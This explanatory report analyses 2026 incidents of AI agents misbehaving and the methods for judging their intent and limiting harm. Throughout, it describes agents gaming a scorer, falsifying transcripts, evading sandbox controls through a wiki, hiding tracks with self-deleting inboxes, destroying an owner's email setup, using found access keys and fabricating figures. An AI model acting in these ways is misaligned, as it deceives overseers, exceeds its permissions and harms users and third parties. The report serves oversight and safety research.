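Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which seems to offer a quick way to learn their intent. METR's investigators, who included Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examined transcripts that included this reasoning. They had an AI model tag the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during the peak hour for joining. Each agent could receive several tags.

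| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or other agents' attempts in private data | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

That is almost four reasons per agent, so looking for a single motive would be misleading. When the model had to choose one main reason for each agent, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or other agents' attempts for about 30. METR concludes that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the scorer worked rather than at stealing answers. But it says that the two motives were often hard to separate and that it had no time to check the tags carefully.

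The agents' reasoning explains behaviour that would otherwise be baffling, and that might have looked like espionage to somebody who saw only their actions. The evaluation, ExploitGym, asked each agent to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate that text without breaking in. OpenAI didn't check how they had obtained it, so they could have submitted it and got a perfect score. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym, which led them to expect a check, and they spent days trying to fool it.

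The agents' choices offer some independent evidence of intent. One of the leading coordinators hoped that Hugging Face's computers might also host the programs it had to attack, and it seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. This comes close to the counterfactual test, because the effort stopped once the expected benefit disappeared. However, the coordinator's transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may instead have run out of budget.

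Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own task to gather information for the other agents. An agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't do that, unless it had nothing to lose. Several of these agents believed they had already spoiled their chances, because the forbidden answer appeared in their transcripts. Another agent removed its experiment minutes before submitting, after deciding the risk to its task was too high.

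The evidence about what the agents knew is better. Many acknowledged in writing that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it counted as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

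Concealment, too, can be an aim or a side effect. In the cases that METR saw, agents falsified transcripts to fool the scorer, and misleading human readers was apparently a side effect. The agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but rarely about hiding from people. There were exceptions, such as an agent that labelled a malicious change to a Hugging Face repository as temporary diagnostics.

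METR gives several reasons for caution. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, and about 5 per cent of the attacking agents ran on the same model. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and its account of the mislabelled change didn't make clear that the agent was being deceptive. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but isn't confident it would have caught them. An early search for deception missed the faked tool outputs. Outsiders can't check much of this, because OpenAI allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning in the published report.

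The conclusion about the scorer deserves a fair amount of confidence, since the agents' reasoning, messages to each other and actions all support it. The conclusion that they rarely tried to hide from humans is much weaker, because it depends on an unreliable reader not having found evidence of it.

### Concealment without the reasoning

Investigators can say less when they have only the traces that agents leave on other people's systems. Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics firm, spent 48 hours using only public data to study OpenAI agents' activity on government and other websites between March and September 2026 (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026, *Rogue Agents Investigation*). The records left by some of the agents' methods were erased or inaccessible, so the firm couldn't rule out that the agents had reached sensitive data.

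The agents opened private accounts on a website-scanning service, which hid their searches, and created temporary email inboxes, one of which would delete itself after 48 hours. The firm could not determine whether this apparent cover-up was deliberate, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says*. A co-founder told the Financial Times that it was possible.

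The agents' sandbox restricted their access to the web, and they used outside services to get round the restrictions. An agent without an email address might also pick a temporary inbox simply because it is the quickest way to register for such a service. The records would disappear whether or not the agent meant to hide them. A wiki administrator, not an agent, deleted one message that Majid and colleagues reproduce, in which an agent asks for help with Australian health data.

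Some press reports were less careful about motive. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites* begins by stating that the agents erased records and opened private accounts to keep auditors from tracing them, and only later mentions that the firm could not establish this. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI’s runaway agents covered their tracks while targeting govt websites* (2026) attributes the phrase "deliberate subterfuge" to the firm's report. AISI described its own incident more carefully, as "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" (quoted in Scientific American).

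The investigator could also rerun the agent with a choice between a public and a private account that are equally quick to open and work equally well. If the agent nearly always picks the private one, but picks each about equally often when told that nobody can see either account, concealment becomes the more likely explanation.

### An email account destroyed to keep a secret

A case in *Agents of Chaos* shows that an agent's motive can remain unclear even when the whole conversation is available. Natalie, a researcher, gave a made-up password to Ash, an agent she did not own, and asked it to keep the secret. When Ash revealed that a secret existed, she asked it to delete the email that contained the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. She kept pressing, and it raised the possibility of resetting the entire email account, which it called a "nuclear" solution. After she approved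 this twice, Ash wiped its own email setup and lost access to its mail.

Ash claimed that the secret was gone, but Ash had deleted only the local setup. Its owner could still see the email on the provider's website, and he had to reinstall the setup by hand.

In one action, Ash protected a secret, obeyed a stranger and destroyed its owner's property. The researchers write that this behaviour is consistent with a conflict between secrecy and obedience but doesn't establish that there was one. They also blame a lack of common sense, since Ash could have suggested that Natalie change the password. They use words such as "believed" only as shorthand for what an agent does and reports, and make no claim about its inner life.

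Two reruns would narrow down Ash's intent. If Ash had a tool for deleting single emails and used it, losing the account was never its aim. If Natalie said she no longer minded about the email and Ash reset the account anyway, it would be protecting the secret for some reason other than her request.

Ash's later account of the incident is of little use as evidence of its intent. The next day, Ash posted on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that the incident confirmed it would refuse harmful requests even from authority figures. Another agent then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. When a model explains its past behaviour, it generates new text from whatever notes it has, and it may not have access to what caused the behaviour.

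### How far to trust written reasoning

Reasoning that an agent writes before acting is better evidence of its intent than an explanation it gives afterwards, but it can still leave out what influenced the action. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., Anthropic, 2025) tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to the answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. In a separate experiment, models learned to exploit flaws in their scoring almost every time, but in most of the test settings their reasoning mentioned this in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

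These models are now old, and using a hint takes little thought. Emmons and co-authors at Google DeepMind (2025) found that models struggle to hide what they are doing when a task is too hard to do without written reasoning. The Hugging Face attack took days of planning, so its agents probably needed their written reasoning, which makes that reasoning more informative. But deleting a table takes a single command, so an agent could do it for a reason it never wrote down.

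Training can make the problem worse. When Baker and co-authors at OpenAI (2025) penalised a model for mentioning cheating in its reasoning, it learned to omit the mentions but kept cheating. METR says that OpenAI tries to avoid training on models' reasoning. METR found no evidence that the July agents had manipulated their reasoning to fool the scorer. One agent's reasoning included the question of whether anybody was logging its thoughts.

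In September 2026 OpenAI reported lower monitorability, which is how well a reader can detect or predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning. A method that worked on the July transcripts may therefore work less well on later models, so investigators should test it again on each one.

Reasoning that sounds innocent is also weaker evidence than reasoning that reveals a bad motive. Suppose the managers with the deleted table start out thinking that a misread instruction is 60 times as likely as a concealed goal. They then read in the agent's reasoning that the employee asked it to clear out the table. An agent that had misread the request would probably write that, say nine times in ten. An agent with a concealed goal would be about as likely to write it, because it makes a good excuse, so the odds stay at about 60 to 1. If the agent had written that it wanted to stop the billing, the odds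 would have shifted sharply towards a concealed goal.

### When the cause changes the decision

Some wrongs depend partly on intent. A lie is a false statement that the speaker believes is false and wants someone else to accept. When Ash claimed that the secret was gone, the mailbox proved that this was false, but not that Ash was lying. A rule can avoid the question of intent by forbidding any report that contradicts a result in the agent's own log. Software can check that rule, but it will catch honest mistakes along with lies and miss lies about anything the log doesn't cover.

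Deliberate underperformance is hard to catch with a rule based only on recorded actions. A model that fails a test of dangerous abilities on purpose can leave the same wrong answers as a model that doesn't know the right ones. Testers can change the incentives, for example by rewarding high scores in one version of the test and threatening restrictions in another. If the score changes with the incentives, the model was able to do better than its lower score. If the score stays the same, the model may lack the ability, or it may have recognised both versions as tests.

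The cause also matters for predicting what the agent will do next. The company should restore the deleted table and remove the agent's permission to delete live data whatever the cause, but its later steps should depend on the diagnosis.

| Cause | When it is likely to happen again | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | When a request is ambiguous | Patch: use exact names, and have the agent ask before deleting |
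| Planted instruction | Whenever outsiders can write text that the agent reads | Patch: separate untrusted text from commands |
| Pursuit of a test score | Whenever cheating is the easiest way to pass | Fix the check, then retrain the model |
| Concealed goal | When the agent has an opportunity and expects to escape notice | Withdraw the model |

Retraining is a poor response to a concealed goal because it may teach the model to hide the goal better, as the experiment by Baker et al. suggests. Withdrawing a model over one ambiguous request would be expensive and pointless. The worst mistake is to treat a concealed goal as a misreading of instructions, because the company then rewrites the instructions and gives the agent another chance.

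The Hugging Face case shows why a patch may not be enough even when the motive seems fairly clear. Impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat, so OpenAI could remove those tasks from ExploitGym. The agents would then have less reason to attack anyone during that evaluation, but they might still do so when an ordinary user gave them an impossible task.

In liability cases, the cause of the agent's action helps determine how to divide the losses. If an outsider planted the order to delete the table, the outsider is at fault, and the company may be as well if it let the agent take commands from support tickets. If the agent misread an employee's vague request, the company will probably bear the loss. If training taught the model to pass checks by any means available, the company has a better claim against the developer. Customers shouldn't have to wait for the dispute over the cause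 to be settled. Under the objective standard that Ayres and Balkin propose, they could recover their losses by showing that no careful administrator would have deleted the table. The company, the developer and any attacker could then argue about the cause among themselves.

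## Harm that remains when the records are perfect

If all five premises hold, the firm with the email agent learns of every breach, because its log is complete, unaltered and enough to tell whether any rule was broken, and someone reads it promptly. But an agent can also do harm without breaking a stated rule, and the argument does not cover that harm. Even when the firm finds a breach, the harm may already be irreversible, or nobody may act on the finding.

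### Permitted actions with unwanted results

An OpenAI model ran a short program to answer a question about the sizes of lakes, and the user then asked for a source. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite that file, and didn't tell the user. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes what seems to be the same case, from October 2025, as an attempt to cheat in a test of how well the model cited public data.

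A perfect log of such a run contains an upload, followed by an answer with a link. If the operator permits uploads and requires a source for every figure, the agent has broken no rule. But the user will take the link as independent confirmation, although the agent wrote the source itself. The agent can satisfy the rule with any link, including one that doesn't give the user the evidence they wanted for the figure.

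The operator can add a rule that cited pages must predate the task. Software can check this, but the agent could still insert its figure into an old wiki page and cite that. A similar gap let the paraphrase pass the client-file rule.

Narrow, expiring permissions remove many of these routes without anyone having to foresee them. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg of the security firm NormCyber recommends giving each agent its own account with the minimum access it needs, and granting permissions for a task instead of permanently. The email agent might be allowed to read one folder and email one lawyer until five o'clock. With only those permissions, it couldn't upload a file to cite, and an attacker who hijacked it at six couldn't use them because they would have expired.

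Narrow permissions require somebody to work out what each task needs before it starts. If they allow too little, the agent keeps stopping to ask for more, and busy staff will be tempted to grant broad permissions to end the interruptions. Narrow permissions also don't control what the agent does within them. The email agent needs permission to write to the lawyer, and that permission lets it send a misleading summary of a contract as well as an accurate one.

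### Fifteen thousand small edits

Harm can also build up from many actions that are each trivial. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI agents used DseWiki, a dormant German wiki for programmers, as a message board. Independent researchers Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published a report and their data on 4 September. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) summarises their timeline.

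Other researchers also used the data to study how the agents behaved. As De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) explain in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, OpenAI was testing the agents on timed questions. Each agent had to look up a number on a public statistics site, wait, and then answer a variation of the same question, five or six times. Agents that had reached the fourth question wrote down the questions and their answers so that agents still on the second could prepare. Nobody had asked them to cooperate, and no agent remembered anything after its run ended.

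Counts of the activity vary. Mint reports more than 15,000 edits, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports roughly 18,000 posts. The researchers' data contain 14,591 revisions across four wikis, including 13,372 on the largest. De Marzo and colleagues count 13,661 edits under 3,099 names after removing accounts the researchers had flagged as human.

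OpenAI had intended to prevent the agents from posting anything on the internet, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*. Willison thinks OpenAI's controls relied on the assumption that an ordinary request for a web page can't change it. On this wiki's old software, such a request could save an edit, so the software that checked the agents' traffic permitted edits that OpenAI had meant to prevent. In the more alarming messages, the agents discussed attacking the wiki or impersonating its moderators.

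One edit takes a moderator a few seconds to deal with and hardly affects a test. But Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* reports that, at the peak, agents were creating about 400 pages a day while the wiki's administrator deleted about 100. They also replaced the front page with their own links, and the administrator had to restore it nine times. Because the agents shared answers, OpenAI's test scores no longer measured what one agent could do alone.

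Limits on rate and total effect are the natural remedy, but they have to cover all the agents together. The 3,099 names made 4.4 edits each on average, so a limit of ten per agent would probably have stopped only a minority of the edits. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. A limit of 100 a day for the whole group would have allowed 700 of them, about 5 per cent, and reaching it on the first day would have given OpenAI a reason to investigate.

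Such a limit is harder to set than this suggests, because the software that checked the traffic evidently didn't recognise the edits as edits. It would have had to limit page requests instead, and the agents needed many of those for the statistics sites. A limit loose enough not to interrupt that honest work would leave room for agents that spread their messages over several sites. Fortune (2026) quotes Slade Byrd as saying the agents "tried a variety of venues".

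Even a few edits can have a large effect if later agents copy them. De Marzo and colleagues found that agents tended to choose pages, names and wording in proportion to how often these appeared in what they could see. For example, a page with a fifth of the last 100 edits attracted about a fifth of the agents choosing an existing page. Simple models in which agents only copy and occasionally invent something new came close to the real patterns. An edit made at a quiet time could influence every group of agents that arrived next, so an outsider could steer the agents by writing on the right page first.

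These models explain where agents wrote and how they worded it, but not why they shared answers. They also rely on what each agent could have read, because nobody logged what it did read. Still, they suggest that behaviour like this can arise without a leader or a plan, and that an investigator who read the agents' logs one at a time would miss most of it. OpenAI could also have removed the benefit of sharing by giving each agent different questions, but it would have had to write many more questions, and scores would have been harder to compare.

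OpenAI confirmed the incident after Reuters reported it. The company called the activity misalignment, meaning the agents had not followed human intentions, and said the incident resembled cases OpenAI had already disclosed. It added that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. The Next Web points out that OpenAI has signed an EU code of practice with reporting deadlines of five days for serious cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm, but accepts that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts fits neither category cleanly. Reporting rules can therefore miss this kind of harm, as rules on single actions do, because each part of it looks minor.

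### Harm that is complete at once

In April 2026 OpenAI gave a group of agents a workbook to complete using only local files. The agents had trouble passing files to one another, so one of them uploaded the files to the public internet and sent the others a link, according to The Indian Express. This broke the instructions, and a good log would show it immediately. But anyone who found the link could have copied the files before a reviewer reacted, and deleting the upload would not delete their copies.

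OpenAI offers its customers a monitor that can stop an agent's conversation when it detects a possible problem. But the agent doesn't wait for the monitor's result before continuing. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns that the monitor can miss problems and advises customers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

A fixed delay, like the one-hour hold on emails described earlier, gives a reviewer time to cancel. For the most serious steps, the operator can require approval from two people. If each wrongly approves one harmful request in ten, and they judge independently, only one in a hundred gets past both. But the second person may trust the first. If the second approves nine in ten of the harmful requests that the first let through, nine in a hundred get past both, compared with ten in a hundred for a single reviewer. Each reviewer should therefore decide without knowing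 the other's answer.

Requiring two approvals also takes a lot of staff time. The company in the earlier example had 10,000 irreversible actions a day. If two people each spent two minutes on every one, the reviews would take 667 hours, a full day's work for more than 80 people. The company could require two approvals for only the 50 most serious actions each day, which would take a little over three hours. It could limit the size of the others, so that one payment can't exceed £500 and one command can't delete more than 100 records.

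Making the action reversible is often cheaper. The firm can send deleted files to a store that keeps them for 30 days and that the agent can't empty. This uses storage and may conflict with a duty to erase personal data, and it can't recall information that has already left the firm.

Delaying an action does not help when waiting is itself harmful. An agent that defends a network may have to cut off an intruder within seconds, and the same power lets it cut off a hospital ward by mistake. Delay also requires the operator to recognise beforehand which steps are irreversible, and few people would have counted a request for a wiki page among them.

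### Flaws that no reader recognises

A full record would expose some of the cases that OpenAI disclosed in September. In one, a model looking for earnings figures used, without authorisation, access keys it had found online, and still couldn't get the figures. It then made them up and presented them as data from the source the user had requested, according to ITPro. A reader who compared the answer with the log would find no record of the model retrieving the figures.

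A subtle defect in code leaves no contradiction in the log. Suppose an agent writes a payment program that loses a payment when two reach the same account at almost the same instant, which happens once in a million payments. The agent runs 10,000 tests, which together have about a 1 per cent chance of triggering the fault, and all of them pass. The log contains every line of the code and every test result, and a reviewer sees sensible code with good tests. Once the program handles ten million payments a day, it loses about ten of them.

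A skilled enough reviewer might still find that defect in the code. In research, the record may not contain the fact that would expose the flaw. Suppose an agent analyses a drug trial and excludes patients who missed their last appointment, which is a common and defensible choice. Those patients stayed at home because the drug had made them ill, but nobody recorded the reason. The agent's record is complete, but no reader could tell from it that the analysis makes the drug look safer than it is.

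The best remedy is to check the work against something the agent didn't produce. A second team can contact the missing patients, or write its own payment program and compare the results. That may double the cost, and if the second team is a copy of the same model, it would probably make the same mistakes. A mathematical proof, like those for Tether's rules, can rule out a certain kind of error, but only if somebody has defined that error precisely.

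Limits on total effect help here too. The company can start by sending only 1 per cent of its payments through the new program. At the same failure rate, it would then lose about one payment every ten days instead of ten a day. But the defect also becomes harder to notice, so after a week without a loss the company may conclude that the program works and use it for all its payments.

### Operators who see a breach and do nothing

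An insurer might use an agent to decide claims and require it to read the medical evidence before refusing one. The log shows that the agent often skips this step. Every wrongful refusal saves the insurer money, so a manager who reads the log has a reason to delay acting. The insurer may also have dismissed the staff who used to handle claims, so stopping the agent would stop the business. Or perhaps nobody knows how to stop the agent, because different departments have given it access to a dozen systems over two years.

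Rehearsed revocation deals with the last two problems. The insurer keeps a list of every key and account that the agent uses. Several times a year it withdraws all of them during working hours, measures how long this takes, confirms that the agent can no longer act, and has people decide claims by hand. The measurement combines usefully with a rate limit:

greatest loss after the alarm = limit per hour × hours needed to stop the agent

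If the agent can pay out at most £2,000 an hour and the rehearsal takes three hours, the insurer can lose up to £6,000 after it decides to act. Halving either the hourly limit or the length of the rehearsal would halve this maximum loss.

The rehearsals interrupt work, and the insurer has to keep enough people who can do the job without the agent. Revocation also doesn't remove what agents have left on other people's systems. When the agents stopped editing on 22 June, only 292 of the wiki's 4,024 pages were gone, so a new agent could still have read the notes of agents that no longer existed.

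Revocation doesn't help either if the operator would rather keep the agent running or keep quiet about it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the wiki activity stopped abruptly after visits from people or entities linked to OpenAI web addresses. The researchers infer that OpenAI's staff found the agents and shut them down. OpenAI may well have acted on this breach, but it didn't disclose the breach publicly. Reuters, quoted by Willison, reports that officials knew for weeks, and that some people at OpenAI, including legal advisers, resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged one.

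The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports OpenAI's explanation that the activity did not amount to a security incident. It adds that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a software package repository. However, OpenAI doesn't always put speed first, since it briefly paused some of its model training in August to add safety measures.

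On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can now flag a case and ask for it to be made public, but OpenAI's own staff decide whether to publish it. The framework should reveal more cases, though it offers less protection where disclosure would hurt the company most.

Outside reviewers with access to the records can fill part of this gap, depending on who sets the terms of that access. OpenAI let METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, and METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions apart from the redactions noted in its report. But Nolan reports that the review covered roughly one week and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told her that such reviewers depend on the company's goodwill for future access, which gives them a reason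 to be lenient.

An outside reviewer would be in a stronger position if a law or contract established a right of access before anything went wrong. The reviewer could then hold a separate copy of the records, choose what to investigate and publish the findings without the operator's consent. Sharing the records is risky because agent logs contain personal data, trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, and each extra copy can leak. The reviewer would also need the power to order a halt, or the support of a regulator who has it. Otherwise, the breach could continue even though both the reviewer and the operator know about it. An outside reviewer would also be no better than the operator at recognising the flaw in the drug trial.

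Outside records can matter even without such an arrangement. The wiki's operator gave the four researchers server logs that OpenAI did not control. The researchers used these logs to recover every edit and the pages that the moderator had deleted.

### Do controls on actions make motives irrelevant?

Some security specialists think that an operator with good controls needn't worry much about an agent's intentions. Cragg tells ITPro that "an agent that cannot delete production data won't," however its instructions are worded. Daniel Card, a security consultant, argues in the same article that agents are just programs, and that an operator can observe, detect, block or respond to everything a program does. Zack Korman, who runs the AI security firm Embroidery, compares relying on an agent's good intentions to handling insider threats just by hiring nice people.

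There are good reasons for this position. Controls work equally against mistakes, hijacking and malice, which is useful because operators can learn little about intent from the records. Operators can also test the controls. For an agent that only drafts emails for a person to send, controls may be nearly all the operator needs.

But Card's claim is about what a program does, and the payment program does nothing suspicious until it loses a payment. Korman also says that storing logs isn't enough, since OpenAI had all the logs and still missed what its agents were doing. He accepts that better intentions reduce how often an agent attempts harm. That matters because controls are rarely perfect and agents can try again. If a control stops 99 per cent of attempts, the chance of harm is 1 per cent after one attempt and 95 per cent after 300 independent attempts. An operator can ignore motives only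 if the controls almost never fail or the agent gets very few attempts.

The opposing view is that controls are a stopgap and can't replace trustworthy agents. The more capable an agent is, the more ways it can find to satisfy a written rule while defeating its purpose. Clark (2026) argues similarly in *Import AI 472* that more capable agents will increasingly find ways to build their own communication systems. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.) OpenAI seems to be moving in this direction too. The newsletter thezvi quotes it as now requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI's head of alignment research, Kai Chen, says the industry hasn't solved alignment or monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed.

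The gap between an agent's rules and what its principals want may not necessarily grow as the agent becomes more capable. A more capable agent understands its principals better, so it should make fewer honest mistakes about what they meant. More capable models can also help operators write rules and review work. But the gap grows if the agent looks for ways round the rules, as the agents on the wiki did when they made backup copies of pages that the moderator was deleting. Anyone who wants to rely on agents being trustworthy has to establish that they are, which is hard if an agent can recognise a test.

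Several kinds of evidence would help to settle the dispute.

| What to examine | Favours action controls | Favours the need for trustworthy agents |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger and stronger models working under the same kinds of control | Harm stays low, and the controls cost no more to maintain | Harm rises, or controls cost more and more to maintain |
| Equally capable models that differ in how often they try to get round rules | Harm is about the same | Harm rises with the number of attempts |
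| Code and research in which models have planted flaws | Reviewers keep finding the same share | Reviewers find fewer as the models improve |
| Real incidents where good controls were in place | Most harm came from a missing or faulty control | Most harm came through permitted actions |

The incidents of 2026 don't settle the matter. ITPro writes that monitoring and controls were lacking in all the documented cases, so those cases are little evidence of how well good controls work. OpenAI describes its six reports as individual instances that don't indicate how often misalignment occurs, so they can't be used to establish a trend either. The case for controls is strongest for narrow tasks with reversible effects and weakest for agents that write software or do research over many days, because these agents need broad permissions and produce work that people struggle to check.
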